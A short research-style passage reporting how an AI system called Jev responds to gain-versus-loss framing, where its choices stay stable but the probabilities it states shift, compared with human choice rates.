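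Jev's probabilities were less stable than its choices. In one experiment, Jev chose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average result, with the outcomes described as either gains or losses. Among people, the share who choose certainty falls from 72% with gains to 22% with losses. Jev chose certainty 100% of the time with gains and 97% with losses, but the probability it gave to the gamble was 34 points higher with losses. In an edited version of the scenario, describing the outcomes as losses lowered that probability by 11 points, while Jev chose certainty every time.
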